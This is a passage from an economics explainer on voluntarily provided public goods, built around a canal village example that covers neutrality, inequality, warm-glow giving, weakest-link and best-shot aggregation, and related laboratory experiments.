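| 60, 30, 30 | 30, 0, 0 | 30 | 900, 900, 900 |
| 60, 40, 20 | 26.7, 6.7, 0 | 33.3 | 1,111, 1,111, 667 |
| 80, 20, 20 | 40, 0, 0 | 40 | 1,600, 800, 800 |
| 120, 0, 0 | 60, 0, 0 | 60 | 3,600, 0, 0 |

In the third row, the two contributors end up equally well off, as contributors with the same tastes always do. The poorest farmer benefits without contributing but is still much worse off than either of them.

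In the last row, one farmer owns everything and buys 60 units of upkeep, which is the efficient amount. This meets Samuelson's condition because the owner values another unit at exactly its cost, and his neighbours' valuations add nothing, since they have no rice to give up. The neighbours have the use of a well-maintained canal but no private consumption.

### Which transfers raise the total?

Upkeep rises with the contributors' combined wealth, so transferring one unit of wealth from a non-contributor to a contributor raises upkeep by $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the number of contributors. A transfer between two non-contributors leaves upkeep unchanged, as long as the recipient stays below the threshold for contributing. Faias and colleagues call the second case *partial neutrality* because total upkeep stays the same but the two farmers' private consumption changes.

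In the canal village, a single formula covers every case. Let $W_k$ be the combined wealth of the $k$ richest farmers. Then

$$G = \max_k \frac{W_k}{k+1}.$$

If $k$ is the true number of contributors, $W_k - kG$ is their total contribution, $G$. For any other $k$, the same expression either leaves out someone's contribution or counts a non-contributor as giving a negative amount, so it can't exceed $G$. With 60, 40 and 20 units, the three candidates for upkeep are 30, 33.3 and 30, and upkeep is the largest, 33.3.

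A transfer that makes wealth more unequal can't reduce the combined wealth of the richest farmers, however many of them we count. So when farmers have the same tastes, more inequality never lowers upkeep, as in Olson's linear share model.

The claim fails when tastes differ, because the contributors may then be poorer than the non-contributors. Suppose two farmers are keen on the canal, with the payoff $x_i \times G^3$, and own 38 units each, while the third has the usual payoff and owns 44. The keen farmers provide 45.6 units of upkeep between them. The third farmer is the richest, but he gives nothing because he owns less than 45.6. If one keen farmer loses a unit to him, wealth becomes more unequal and upkeep falls to 45. Cornes and Hartley therefore rank actors by *dropout value*, the total at which an actor stops giving, rather than by wealth. Here it is 44 for the richest farmer and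 114 for each keen farmer.

### Large groups

Everyone in a village of 100 would contribute only if each farmer had at least 99 percent of the average wealth, compared with 75 percent in a village of three. Even slight inequality therefore leaves some people in a large group contributing nothing.

*Privately provided public goods in a large economy* (Andreoni, 1988) shows that as a group grows, the fraction of its members who contribute shrinks towards zero. If everyone has the same tastes, those who still contribute are the richest. Each newcomer whose wealth is above the threshold for contributing adds to the total, which raises the threshold, and the poorest contributors stop giving.

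The table below shows how quickly this happens in the canal village. In each row, the farmers' wealth is spread evenly between 20 and 60 units, so the average is 40.

| Farmers | Contributors | Fraction contributing | Upkeep $G$ | Gift of the richest farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 67% | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 42.7 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 16 | 16% | 53.6 | 6.4 |
| 10,000 | 172 | 1.7% | 59.3 | 0.7 |

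Upkeep approaches 60, the wealth of the richest farmer, and can't go above it. The efficient amount is half of the village's total wealth, or 2,000 units for 100 farmers and 200,000 for 10,000.

The number of contributors still grows even though their fraction shrinks. Cornes and Hartley point out that it may grow so large that total contributions hardly change when the contributors become richer. In that case, a large group has what they call approximate neutrality, meaning that ordinary redistribution has little effect on the total, whoever gains or loses. This wouldn't apply to a transfer that made someone far richer than anybody had been before.

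Faias and colleagues report a related result that Fries, Golding and Romano published in 1991, using a slightly different model: only one type of actor contributes in a group that is large but finite. The canal village behaves similarly if its farmers come in three types, with 60, 40 and 20 units. With one farmer of each type, the richest two contribute. With two of each, upkeep is 40, and the farmers who own 40 have just stopped giving. With ten of each, the ten richest give 5.5 units apiece and upkeep is 54.5. From two of each type onward, the fraction who contribute stays at a third, because the richest farmers are all equally rich, so none stops giving before the others.

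Andreoni took his result as evidence against the model. He concluded that it fails to match even the broadest facts about charity and has little, if any, predictive power. He argued for adding other motives for giving, and later mentioned National Public Radio and the American Red Cross as organisations that the model probably doesn't describe. The objection is strong for charities with many small donors. It is weaker for a handful of countries or firms, because the model doesn't predict that the fraction who contribute will shrink towards zero in such a small group.

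### Why equality isn't the best distribution in this model

*In praise of inequality* (de Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) argues that the government can raise social welfare by making wealth so unequal that only the rich contribute, even though contributors with the same tastes end up equally well off without redistribution.

*Should Income Inequality be Praised?* (Itaya and Mizushima, 2016) defines social welfare as a score that combines everyone's payoffs. The score rises with each person's payoff and treats people symmetrically, so a small gain counts equally for two people who are equally well off. It can still give extra weight to people who have less.

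In the first two rows of the earlier table, wealth of 40, 40 and 40 produces the same payoffs as wealth of 60, 30 and 30, so the two distributions have the same score. In the second, the poorer farmers are exactly at the threshold. If we move one more unit from each of them to the richest farmer, upkeep rises to 31, his payoff rises from 900 to 961, and theirs fall from 900 to 899. If we instead move a smaller amount $t$ from each, each poor farmer loses only $t^2$, while the rich farmer gains more than $60t$. For a small enough $t$ the score must go up, so equality can't have been the best distribution.

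This works because all three farmers are equally well off at the threshold, so a unit of wealth is worth the same to each. The direct gains and losses from the transfer therefore cancel out. But the rich farmer spends part of his gain on the canal, which also benefits his neighbours. When they were still contributing, they would have offset this extra upkeep by cutting their own contributions, but they now contribute nothing and so can't offset it.

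The best level of inequality depends heavily on how the payoffs are scored. If each poor farmer owns $p$ units, with $p$ no more than 30, the sum of the payoffs is $3{,}600 - p^2$, which is highest when the poor own nothing. Multiplying the payoffs instead penalises low payoffs much more, and the best distribution is then 80, 20 and 20. A government that cared only about the worst-off farmer would refuse even the first small transfer, since it makes the poor worse off.

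Dasgupta's *Why Praise Inequality?* (2009) shows that any given amount of inequality is excessive under some preferences. So unless we know people's preferences, we can't use the 1997 result to rule out that a small transfer from rich to poor would raise welfare. Dasgupta also found that full equality can be best if the good is *impure*, meaning it only partly has the properties of a public good.

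The result also changes when there is more than one shared good. Two people may then pay for different goods, so neither can offset what the other does. *Does Equal Income Maximize Social Welfare When Multiple Pure Public Goods Are Privately Provided?* (Itaya, Mizushima and Myles, 2025) finds that welfare can peak around equality as well as at unequal distributions. Itaya and Mizushima also consider a rich person who cares about the poor one and gives him money directly. A policy that takes money from the poor person then has no effect, because the rich person gives it back.

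Itaya and Mizushima were partly responding to how far the 1997 conclusion is from actual policy. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the average Gini coefficient in 2012 was 0.46 before taxes and transfers and 0.31 after them. Governments redistribute for many reasons unrelated to voluntary contributions, so this gap doesn't refute the theorem. But the theorem leaves those reasons out, along with the most obvious alternative, which is for a government to require each of the three equal farmers to pay the efficient 20 units. Their payoffs would add up to the same 3,600 as when one farmer owns everything, and nobody would be destitute. *Income Distribution, Taxation, and the Private Provision of Public Goods* (Itaya, de Meza and Myles, 2002) makes this kind of restriction explicit. Its recommendation to create some non-contributors is for a government that can use only income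 taxes.

### A laboratory test

*The trade-off between welfare and equality in a public good experiment* (Rouaix, Figuieres and Willinger, 2015) tested the 1997 prediction with 128 students in groups of four. In one half of the experiment, each member received 20 tokens a round. In the other half, two members received 35 and two received 5. The order of the halves varied between groups.

A selfish player did best by keeping up to 13 tokens and contributing any above that fixed threshold, whatever the others did. Inequality should therefore have raised the group's total contribution from 28 tokens to 44 and made everyone better off, with payoffs rising from 784 points to 840 for the poor and 1,024 for the rich.

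Group payoffs rose with inequality by about as much as predicted. The rich players gained, but the earnings of the poor did not change significantly. The poor also kept contributing when the model predicted they would give nothing. Players who had started out equal and then become poor gave 1.2 tokens on average, compared with 2.6 for players who had been poor all along. Rouaix and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing an inequality created at their expense, though they did not design the experiment to isolate that motive. If they are right, the way a group becomes unequal affects how much it provides, which the model does not account for.

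### When can everyone gain?

In the three-farmer village, the poor lose slightly from the transfer. *Pareto-Improving Redistribution and Pure Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 2000) showed that they can gain when there are more non-contributors. Suppose one farmer owns 60 units and four others own 30 each. The rich farmer gives 30, the others give nothing, and everyone's payoff is 900. Now move 1 unit from each poor farmer to the rich one, who then owns 64. He gives 32, so his payoff rises to 32 × 32 = 1,024. Each poor farmer keeps 29 units and gets 29 × 32 = 928. The transfer is a Pareto improvement because everyone is better off.

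Each poor farmer gave up one unit of wealth and received two more units of upkeep, because three others gave up a unit at the same time. None of them would do this alone, because a single unit given to the rich farmer adds only half a unit of upkeep, which isn't worth a unit of wealth to them.

More generally, suppose that $m$ non-contributors give up one unit each and that the contributors put a fraction $\rho$ of whatever they receive into the good. The total then rises by $m\rho$. If a non-contributor values another unit of the good at $v$ units of private consumption, he gains from a small transfer when

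$$v\,m\,\rho > 1.$$

Cornes and Sandler identify these conditions: many non-contributors, a high value of the good to them, and a strong response by the contributors. In the example, $v$ is 1, $m$ is 4 and $\rho$ is one half, so the left side is 2. With only two non-contributors it could be at most 1, which is why the poor can't gain in the three-farmer village. They could gain if the rich farmer put more than half of any extra wealth into the canal.

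The poor gain only up to a point, because as they lose wealth, another unit of upkeep becomes less valuable to them relative to another unit of rice. Their payoff peaks at about 1,012, when each has given up 7.5 units, and falls back to 900 when each has given up 15. By then the rich farmer's payoff has quadrupled.

Faias and colleagues note that large groups provide the right conditions for such transfers because they have few contributors and many non-contributors. In the village of 100 farmers, 84 contribute nothing. Even the poorest of them, who owns 20 units, would gain if all 84 gave the same small amount to the 16 contributors.

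The outcome depends on everyone valuing the good. If some of the poor had no land along the canal, $v$ would be zero for them, and they would just be paying for their neighbours' water. The outcome also depends on the rich farmer responding as the model assumes, since he can spend the money as he likes. In the example he keeps half of it. Spending the 4 units directly on the canal wouldn't change this as long as he still contributes, because he would cut his own contribution from 30 to 28, and upkeep would be 32 either way.

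An authority that could make the poor give up their wealth could presumably also make the rich contribute. If the five farmers owned 36 units each and had to contribute 18, upkeep would total 90 and each farmer's payoff would be 1,620, well above the highest payoff the poor can get by enriching one neighbour.

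## When does neutrality fail, and do people behave as it predicts?

Neutrality can fail even in a village where every farmer gives, because the proof also assumes that farmers care how clear the canal is but not who cleared it. It assumes, too, that a unit of wealth buys the same amount of upkeep whoever spends it, that prices don't change, and that there is a single shared good which everybody enjoys in full. The economists Boadway and Keen, whom Faias and colleagues quote, called the model's results on neutrality and inequality "apparently implausible", and many later papers drop one of these assumptions. In all the cases below, the total is still the plain sum of what people provide.

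The standard model assumes that each actor takes the others' contributions as given, but neutrality can hold without this assumption. Suppose everyone expects that contributing an extra unit will change the others' contributions by some fixed amount. The total then differs from the standard model's, but Faias and colleagues report a proof by Dasgupta and Itaya that redistribution among contributors still doesn't affect it.

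### Farmers who like to give

A farmer in the standard model would be pleased if a neighbour took over his share of the work, since he'd have the same canal and more rice. But real donors often want to contribute themselves. Andreoni (1989), in *Giving with Impure Altruism*, therefore let an actor's own gift enter the payoff separately, as $U_i(x_i, G, g_i)$. He called the extra satisfaction from giving a *warm glow*.

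Suppose one of the three farmers has the payoff $x_i \times (G + g_i)$. His own work counts twice, once because it clears the canal and once because he did it. His neighbours have the usual payoff $x_i \times G$, and all three own 40 units. When the total is $G$, he gives $(2w_i - G)/3$ and each neighbour gives $w_i - G$. The three contributions add up to $G$ only when $G$ is 32, so he gives 16 and each neighbour gives 8.

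Although he gives the most, upkeep falls to 31.5 if 5 units of wealth move from a neighbour to him, and rises to 32.5 if 5 units move from him to a neighbour. In the second case he cuts his gift by only 3.5, because he likes giving, while the neighbour who gained gives 4.5 more and the other neighbour gives 0.5 less. Faias and colleagues state Andreoni's general rule that a transfer raises the total if and only if the recipient is more altruistic than the person who loses, where "altruistic" means caring about the total rather than about one's own part in it.

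If all three farmers felt the same warm glow, upkeep would be 40 and small transfers wouldn't change it, but they would change private consumption. A farmer who gained 3 units would give 2 and keep 1, so he would be better off, which cannot happen under full neutrality.

The glow also makes crowding out incomplete. If a government taxes each of these three farmers 5 units and spends the 15 on the canal, private contributions fall by 12.5 instead of 15, so upkeep rises from 40 to 42.5. In a follow-up, *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (1990), Andreoni calibrated the model and found that it fits observed giving better than the standard one. That test is fairly easy to pass, because the standard model allows only complete crowding out, while the strength of the glow can be adjusted to match a range of estimates.

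### When one contributor gets more for his money

Now suppose two farmers share the canal. One has a shovel and gets one unit of upkeep for each unit of wealth he spends. The other has a digger and gets two. Both have the payoff $x_i \times G$. If $p_i$ is the upkeep that farmer $i$ gets per unit of wealth, he stops giving when $p_i x_i = G$, and so keeps $G/p_i$ for himself. As long as both contribute, adding up what they provide yields

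$$G = \frac{p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2}{3}.$$

A unit of wealth therefore counts for twice as much when the digger's owner has it.

| Wealth (shovel, digger) | Wealth spent on the canal | Upkeep $G$ | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 40 | 20, 15 | 20 + 30 = 50 | 2,500, 1,250 |
| 67, 43 | 16, 17.5 | 16 + 35 = 51 | 2,601, 1,300 |
| 55, 55 | 0, 27.5 | 0 + 55 = 55 | 3,025, 1,512 |

Moving wealth to the more productive farmer makes both farmers better off. The shovel's owner would give up the money voluntarily, and a transfer of 15 units is the best amount for him. The transfer also makes wealth more equal, so in this example inequality was reducing upkeep. If the richer farmer had owned the digger, a transfer that made wealth less equal would have raised upkeep instead.

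Contributors with the same tastes no longer end up equally well off. The digger's owner keeps half as much for himself as his neighbour does, because upkeep costs him less and he goes on buying it after his neighbour would stop. At the original wealth levels, he would do better without the digger. If both farmers used shovels, each would have a payoff of about 1,344. The digger lowers its owner's payoff to 1,250, because the neighbour responds by spending 20 units on the canal instead of 33.

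### When prices move

In models with several private goods, a transfer of wealth can change prices. Suppose wealth passes from one person to another, and neither gives to the canal. The first would have bought cloth with it, but the second buys cement. If canal repairs also use cement, they become more expensive, and the people who contribute to the canal may change how much they give.

Faias and colleagues attribute the formal analysis to Villanacci and Zenginobuz, who assumed that the shared good becomes more expensive to produce as its quantity rises. Under this assumption, a transfer from a non-contributor to a contributor can reduce provision, whereas in the simple model it always increases it. Transfers of money among contributors remain neutral because nobody's private spending changes, so prices stay the same.

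Neutrality requires contributors to ignore their own influence on prices. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that it fails when they take this influence into account, even if they are countries with identical technology, preferences and endowments. A farmer can safely ignore his effect on the price of cement, but a large country buying equipment for a shared project probably can't ignore its effect on the equipment's price.

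### A canal and a road

With more than one shared good, people may pay for different things. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) gives an example with two people and two goods. The two could be a rice farmer who cares more about the canal, $C$, and a carter who cares more about the road, $R$. Their payoffs are $x_1 C^2 R$ and $x_2 C R^2$, and together they own 90 units.

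| Wealth (farmer, carter) | Canal (farmer's gift + carter's gift) | Road (farmer's gift + carter's gift) |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 70 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0 + 40 = 40 |
| 30, 60 | 20 + 0 = 20 | 0 + 40 = 40 |
| 45, 45 | 30 + 0 = 30 | 0 + 30 = 30 |
| 60, 30 | 40 + 0 = 40 | 0 + 20 = 20 |
| 70, 20 | 40 + 0 = 40 | 10 + 10 = 20 |

Transfers between the carter and the farmer are neutral when the carter is rich enough to give to both projects. The farmer never pays for the road, but one project that both of them support is enough for neutrality. When the farmer owns between 30 and 60 units, each pays only for his favourite, and every 3 units of wealth that move from the carter to the farmer shift 2 units of spending from the road to the canal. The distribution of wealth then affects how spending is split between the projects, but the total stays at 60.

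The village can then easily end up with the wrong mix of road and canal. When the farmer owns 60 units, another unit of road is worth 2 to the farmer and the carter combined, while another unit of canal is worth only 1.25. Both could gain by shifting some spending from the canal to the road if the carter compensated the farmer out of his own consumption. Cornes and Itaya find that in this example the mix is right only when wealth is equal or one person owns everything.

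Neutrality can also extend to people who have no project in common. Suppose Ana gives only to the canal, Ben gives to both the canal and the road, and Carla gives only to the road. If 5 units of wealth move from Ana to Carla, Ana gives 5 less to the canal, Ben moves 5 units of his own from the road to the canal, and Carla gives 5 more to the road. Both totals are unchanged. The same holds for longer chains, as long as the transfer isn't larger than any of the contributions that have to shrink. Faias and colleagues connect this with Bernheim and Bagwell's more general proposition that redistribution is neutral whenever people have enough links to one another to undo it.

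### When only the neighbours benefit

Faias and colleagues point to newer research, such as a 2019 paper by Allouch and King, in which contributors interact only with their neighbors in a network. An example with three farmers in a line shows how much this can change. The middle farmer's clearing helps all three, but the farmers at the ends are too far apart to help each other. Each farmer's payoff is private consumption multiplied by the upkeep within reach.

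If the three farmers own 40, 50 and 40 units, they give 15, 10 and 15. If 4 units of wealth then move from the first farmer to the middle one, they own 36, 54 and 40 and give 10, 16 and 12. Total contributions fall from 40 to 38, even though everyone still gives. The middle farmer's payoff falls from 1,600 to 1,444, while the payoff of the farmer who lost the 4 units rises from 625 to 676.

So the transfer harms the person who receives it and helps the person who makes it. When the middle farmer contributes 6 more units, the farmers at the two ends cut back by a total of 8. In the original village, each of them would have partly made up for the other's cut. Here they have no reason to, since neither benefits from the other's work.

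### Do people behave this way?

*The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Income Distributions* (Chan, Mestelman and colleagues, 1996) tested the standard model in the laboratory. It compared groups of three equally wealthy players with groups of one rich and two poor players who had the same total to spend. The distribution stayed fixed for all 15 rounds. A player's payoff was $x_i + G + x_i G$, which leads to the same choices as the canal payoff. Mild inequality should therefore have left total contributions unchanged, and large inequality should have raised them.

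Group totals fitted both predictions, but poor individuals gave more than the model predicts and rich individuals gave less. An earlier conference paper, *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods under Varying Endowment Distributions* (1992), compared five distributions and reported a preliminary result that contributions fell as endowments became more equal.

These experiments compared different groups, so nobody became richer or poorer. Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger (2009), in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, instead redistributed wealth within groups of four. Each member had 20 tokens for ten rounds, and then two had 15 and two had 25. In other groups the order was reversed. The experiment by Rouaix and colleagues moved players between 20 tokens and either 5 or 35. It used the same payoffs, so the results can be compared.

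| Change in a player's tokens | Predicted change in gift | Observed change in gift |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 15 | −5 | −4.5 |
| 20 to 25 | +5 | +2.5 |
| 15 to 20 | +5 | +2.7 |
| 25 to 20 | −5 | −3.7 |
| 20 to 5 | −7 | −8.0 |
| 20 to 35 | +15 | +12.2 |
| 5 to 20 | +7 | +6.1 |
| 35 to 20 | −15 | −13.9 |

Players moved in the predicted direction every time, but usually not far enough. The first four rows come from the small redistribution, which should have been neutral, and Maurice and colleagues found no statistically significant change in group totals. However, the average group gave 4 tokens less, about a tenth of its total, when wealth became unequal. With only eight groups for each order of play, the test could easily miss an effect of that size.

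The payoffs also made this an easy test, because a selfish player's best gift didn't depend on what the others gave. The adjustments could therefore cancel out without players responding to each other. The 1996 design required players to respond to each other, and in that experiment individual behaviour departed from the model.

One possible reason is a sense of fairness. Chan, Godby and colleagues propose in *Equity theory and the voluntary provision of public goods* that people feel uncomfortable giving a larger or smaller share of their income than others do. Without that discomfort, the model predicts that farmers in the canal village with 45, 40 and 35 units will give 15, 10 and 5, so the richest gives the largest share of his wealth. If they all gave a quarter of their wealth instead, the richest would give less than predicted and the poorest more, as in the experiments, and total upkeep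 would still be 30.

A constant group total is therefore weak evidence for the theorem, since proportional giving would also keep the total constant. Large redistributions distinguish the two explanations. If everyone gave a fixed fraction of their wealth, the large redistribution in Rouaix and colleagues' experiment would not have changed group totals, whereas the standard model predicts a difference of 16 tokens. Contributions rose by 8.4 tokens when wealth became unequal and fell by 15.7 when it became equal. Self-interest seems to explain most of this, along with some reluctance to let the rich pay for everything.

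Many other experiments use a simpler game, in which each token given has the same fixed return and selfish players would give nothing however much they own. These games can't test neutrality, but they show how inequality affects the generosity that the model leaves out. Rouaix and colleagues cite Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of 27 experimental studies, which found that unequal endowments reduce contributions. Results vary across individual experiments, and some found no effect.

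### What the theorem is still good for

Neutrality predicts individual contributions poorly. It's a reasonable first guess about the total for a small group whose members all contribute, at least when the transfer is modest and everyone benefits from everyone's work.

The neutrality result is also useful in arguments about policy. Anyone who expects a transfer among contributors to raise provision has to name the assumption that fails, and the right recipient depends on which one it is. If costs differ, the money should go to whoever can provide the good most cheaply. If some people give for the warm glow of giving, it should go to those who care more about the result. These people may not be the richest in the group, so anyone arguing for concentrating wealth has to show that the rich are cheaper providers or care more about the result.

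## How does the answer change with the way contributions combine?

So far, total upkeep has been the sum of what the farmers provide. That works for clearing silt, because it doesn't matter who digs it out. But if each farmer builds the flood bank along his own field, protection depends on the lowest section, because water comes through there and extra height elsewhere does nothing. And if each farmer can buy a pump but the village has use only for the strongest, the benefit depends on that pump alone.

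The *aggregation technology* is the rule that turns individual contributions into the total. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three such rules:

$$\text{sum: } G = \sum_i g_i \qquad \text{weakest link: } G = \min_i g_i \qquad \text{best shot: } G = \max_i g_i$$

The weakest-link rule applies when any member can limit the total by contributing little, as when each is responsible for one link of a chain. The best-shot rule applies when there is a single overwhelming prize that anyone's effort might win.

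### The same transfer under three rules

Let the farmers keep the payoff $x_i \times G$, where $G$ is now the height of the bank or the power of the pump.

With the flood bank, no farmer builds higher than the neighbour who builds lowest, and none spends more than half his wealth. In the best equilibrium, each farmer therefore gives an amount equal to half the poorest farmer's wealth. With the pump, one farmer spends half his wealth and the others give nothing. In the best equilibrium, the richest farmer pays.

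| Rule | Wealth | Contributions | $G$ | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 40, 40, 40 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 900, 900, 900 |
| Sum | 60, 40, 20 | 26.7, 6.7, 0 | 33.3 | 1,111, 1,111, 667 |
| Weakest link | 40, 40, 40 | 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Weakest link | 60, 40, 20 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 500, 300, 100 |
| Best shot | 40, 40, 40 | 20, 0, 0 | 20 | 400, 800, 800 |
| Best shot | 60, 40, 20 | 30, 0, 0 | 30 | 900, 1,200, 600 |

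Moving 20 units from one farmer to another raises provision under the sum and the best shot, and halves it under the weakest link. When farmers have equal tastes, any transfer from a poorer farmer to a richer one never raises provision under the weakest link, because it can't make the poorest farmer richer. It also never lowers provision under the best shot in the best equilibrium, because it can't make the richest farmer poorer.

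Neutrality fails even for tiny transfers among people who all contribute. If one of three equal farmers loses one unit to a neighbour, the height of the bank falls from 20 to 19.5. The neighbour could afford to build higher, but he would gain nothing by it.

Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is milder under the weakest link than under the sum, and worse under the best shot. In the example of the three equal farmers, raising the bank by one unit takes one unit from each farmer and is worth one unit to each, so the bank is already at its efficient height. Under the sum, one more unit costs 1 and is worth 3 to the group. With the pump, one more unit of power costs 1 and is worth 5 to the group, because the two farmers who didn't pay still have 40 units each and would each give up 2 for it.

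Hirshleifer used the weakest-link case to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. When a community's survival depends on each person doing his duty, someone who shirks also endangers himself.

But the flood bank is efficient only if the farmers are equally wealthy. If they own 60, 40 and 20 units, one more unit of bank is worth 9 to the village but still costs only 3.

### Will the group reach the best equilibrium?

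All these totals are for the best equilibrium, but under the weakest link there are many others. If two of the equal farmers build to a height of 5, the third's best choice is to build to 5 too. Any common height from 0 to 20 is an equilibrium, and all the farmers prefer the higher ones.

Hirshleifer (1985), in a correction also titled *From weakest-link to best-shot*, maintained that the actors end up at the top of this range. Cornes and Hartley doubt this because experiments haven't supported the idea that people settle on the equilibrium that is best for everyone. They also studied rules that approach the weakest link without reaching it. Each of these rules has a single equilibrium, which for three equal farmers approaches a height of 10, not 20. Under a near-weakest-link rule, a farmer who adds a unit on his own raises the total by about a third of a unit, so some free riding returns.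 The same calculation for farmers who own 60, 40 and 20 gives a height of about 7.6, so inequality still lowers provision, but by less.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding under the weakest link and the most under the best shot, as the theory predicts. But their players moved in sequence, which makes it much easier to match a partner's contribution.

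Under the best shot, the richest farmer may not be the one who pays. When the farmers own 60, 40 and 20 units, there is a second equilibrium in which the middle farmer buys a pump of power 20 and the richest buys nothing. The richest farmer prefers this equilibrium because his payoff is 1,200 instead of 900. The village then has the same pump as under equality, so it gains nothing from inequality. The others can be sure that the richest farmer will pay only when he owns more than twice as much as anyone else.

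This can make it worthwhile to give money to someone richer. Cornes and Hartley give an example with two equally wealthy people, one of whom expects to pay for the public good alone. If we scale their example up to two farmers with 40 units each, the farmer who pays gets 400 and the free rider gets 800. If the payer gives his neighbour 20 units, the neighbour has 60, and the only remaining equilibrium is that the neighbour buys a pump of power 30. The giver then gets 600 and the neighbour gets 900.

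### Paying for somebody else's link

Under the weakest link, money may flow voluntarily in the opposite direction, from rich to poor. The farmer with 60 units would like a bank of height 30, but he gets 10 because the poorest farmer won't build any higher. He can get a higher bank by giving the poorest farmer some of his money.

Each unit he hands over raises the bank by half a unit, and he must then add half a unit to his own stretch to match. The half unit of height therefore costs him 1.5 units of consumption. At the start he values it at 2.5, so he gains by giving. He stops after 6.7 units:

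| | Richest | Middle | Poorest | Height of bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff without a gift | 500 | 300 | 100 | 10 |
| Payoff with a gift of 6.7 | 533 | 356 | 178 | 13.3 |

The economist Simon Vicary pointed this out in 1990. Lei, Tucker and Vesely (2007), in *Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods*, quote his remark that such gifts "involve no altruism on the part of donors". They also set out a two-stage game that follows Vicary and Sandler (2002), in *Weakest-link public goods*. Two countries first decide what to give each other and then what to contribute. If $a$ is the weight of the shared good in the payoff $x^{1-a}G^a$, the rich country gains from giving cash whenever the poor one owns less than

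$$\frac{a}{1+a}$$

of their combined wealth. The canal payoff leads to the same choices as $a = 1/2$, so the cutoff is one third. The rich country tops the poor one up to exactly that fraction, however poor it was to begin with. Once gifts are possible, inequality beyond the cutoff therefore does no further damage to the shared good.

Gifts repair only part of the harm. A bank of 13.3 is well below the 20 that three equal farmers would build, and the middle farmer gains 56 without giving anything. If there are several rich farmers, each would rather that another made the gift, so help for the weakest is itself an ordinary shared good, where contributions add up.

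In this example it doesn't matter whether the richest farmer gives 6.7 units of money or builds 6.7 units of the poor farmer's bank himself, because the poor farmer adjusts his own work. Lei and colleagues tested this equivalence with 140 students, who played 30 rounds in fixed pairs. Theory predicted a shared good of 3 in every version of their game. Without gifts, the poor player would have supported at most 2 when inequality was mild and 1 when it was strong.

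| Wealth of the pair | Best level without gifts (theory) | Cash gifts (observed) | Gifts in kind (observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

(The observed figures are averages over the last 20 rounds.)

Gifts seem to have helped a lot under strong inequality and only a little under mild inequality, although there was no group without gifts to compare with. Cash worked better when inequality was mild, mainly because players matched their contributions more closely. Gifts in kind worked better when it was strong, partly because poor players who received cash spent too much of it on themselves. Rich players who could choose preferred to give in kind at both levels of inequality, even when cash would have served them better.

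Jayaraman and Kanbur (1999), in *International Public Goods and the Case for Foreign Aid*, apply the same reasoning to rich and poor countries. Under the weakest link, a rich country may gain by making a poor one richer. Under the best shot, a transfer to the poor country only reduces what the rich one provides, so a self-interested donor transfers nothing and provides the good itself. Fighting a single disease can involve both rules. Developing a vaccine is probably best-shot, whereas immunising people is closer to weakest-link, because infection persists wherever coverage is lowest. Jayaraman and Kanbur add that research in a rich country helps a poor one only if it addresses the poor country's needs, is freely available and can be used with the capacity the poor country has.

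### When efforts are partly replaceable

Weeding falls between the sum and the weakest link, because a farmer who weeds twice as hard makes up for only some of his neighbour's neglect. The finding of Ray and colleagues that equal shares are often best comes from a model of this middle ground. As in the linear share model, actor $i$ receives $s_i V(G) - g_i$, but contributions now combine as

$$G = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i^{\,1-\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}, \qquad V(G) = G^{\alpha}, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

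The number $\sigma$ measures how hard it is to replace one farmer's effort with another's. At $\sigma = 0$ the formula is the plain sum, and as $\sigma$ grows without limit the formula approaches the weakest link. The reciprocal, $1/\sigma$, is the *elasticity of substitution*. If the elasticity is two and one farmer's work becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to another's, the cheapest way to get the same result uses about 2 percent less of the first farmer's work relative to the second's.

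Ray and colleagues call a division of shares *unimprovable* if no other division yields a higher joint surplus. They proved that when the elasticity is two or lower, only equal shares are unimprovable, and any step towards equality raises the surplus. For every elasticity above two, there are some group sizes for which equal shares are not best.

The canal shows where the two comes from. Take the earlier benefit function, $V(G) = 20\sqrt{G}$, and set the elasticity to exactly two. The village's total benefit is then

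$$20\left(\sqrt{g_1} + \sqrt{g_2} + \sqrt{g_3}\right).$$

A farmer with share $s_i$ gives $100 s_i^2$, which adds $200 s_i$ to the total benefit. The shares add up to 1, so the benefit is 200 however the farmers divide the land. The cost is $100(s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2)$, which is lowest when the shares are equal.

When the elasticity is two and land passes from a small owner to a big one, the big owner's extra work exactly replaces the benefit that the small owner no longer produces, but it takes more effort than the small owner's work did. Less equal shares reduce the benefit when the elasticity is below two and increase it when the elasticity is above two, where Olson's argument that a large owner has more reason to contribute begins to matter.

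The table gives the joint surplus for three ways of dividing the land. (The numbers are comparable only within a row, because changing the elasticity also changes how much any set of efforts achieves.)

| Elasticity | Three equal shares | Two farmers with half each | One farmer owns everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 167 | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 96 | 106 | 100 |
| 4 | 80 | 94 | 100 |
| Infinite (plain sum) | 56 | 75 | 100 |

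At an elasticity of three, the best of these divisions gives equal shares to a few members and nothing to the rest. Ray and colleagues often found this pattern in simulations, though in some cases the best division was between two unequal owners. A single owner was best only when the elasticity was above a threshold, which ranged from roughly 3 to 4.5 depending on $\alpha$.

Whether real efforts are more or less replaceable than this is an empirical question. The Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for many kinds of production, has an elasticity of one, well inside the range where equality does better.

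The model also assumes that the tenth hour of work is no more tiring than the first. If work gets more tiring the more of it people do, the critical elasticity rises above two. The model's formula implies that if the burden grows with the square of effort, equal shares are best even when efforts simply add up. This limits Olson's case more than the table suggests, at least where people contribute labour rather than money.

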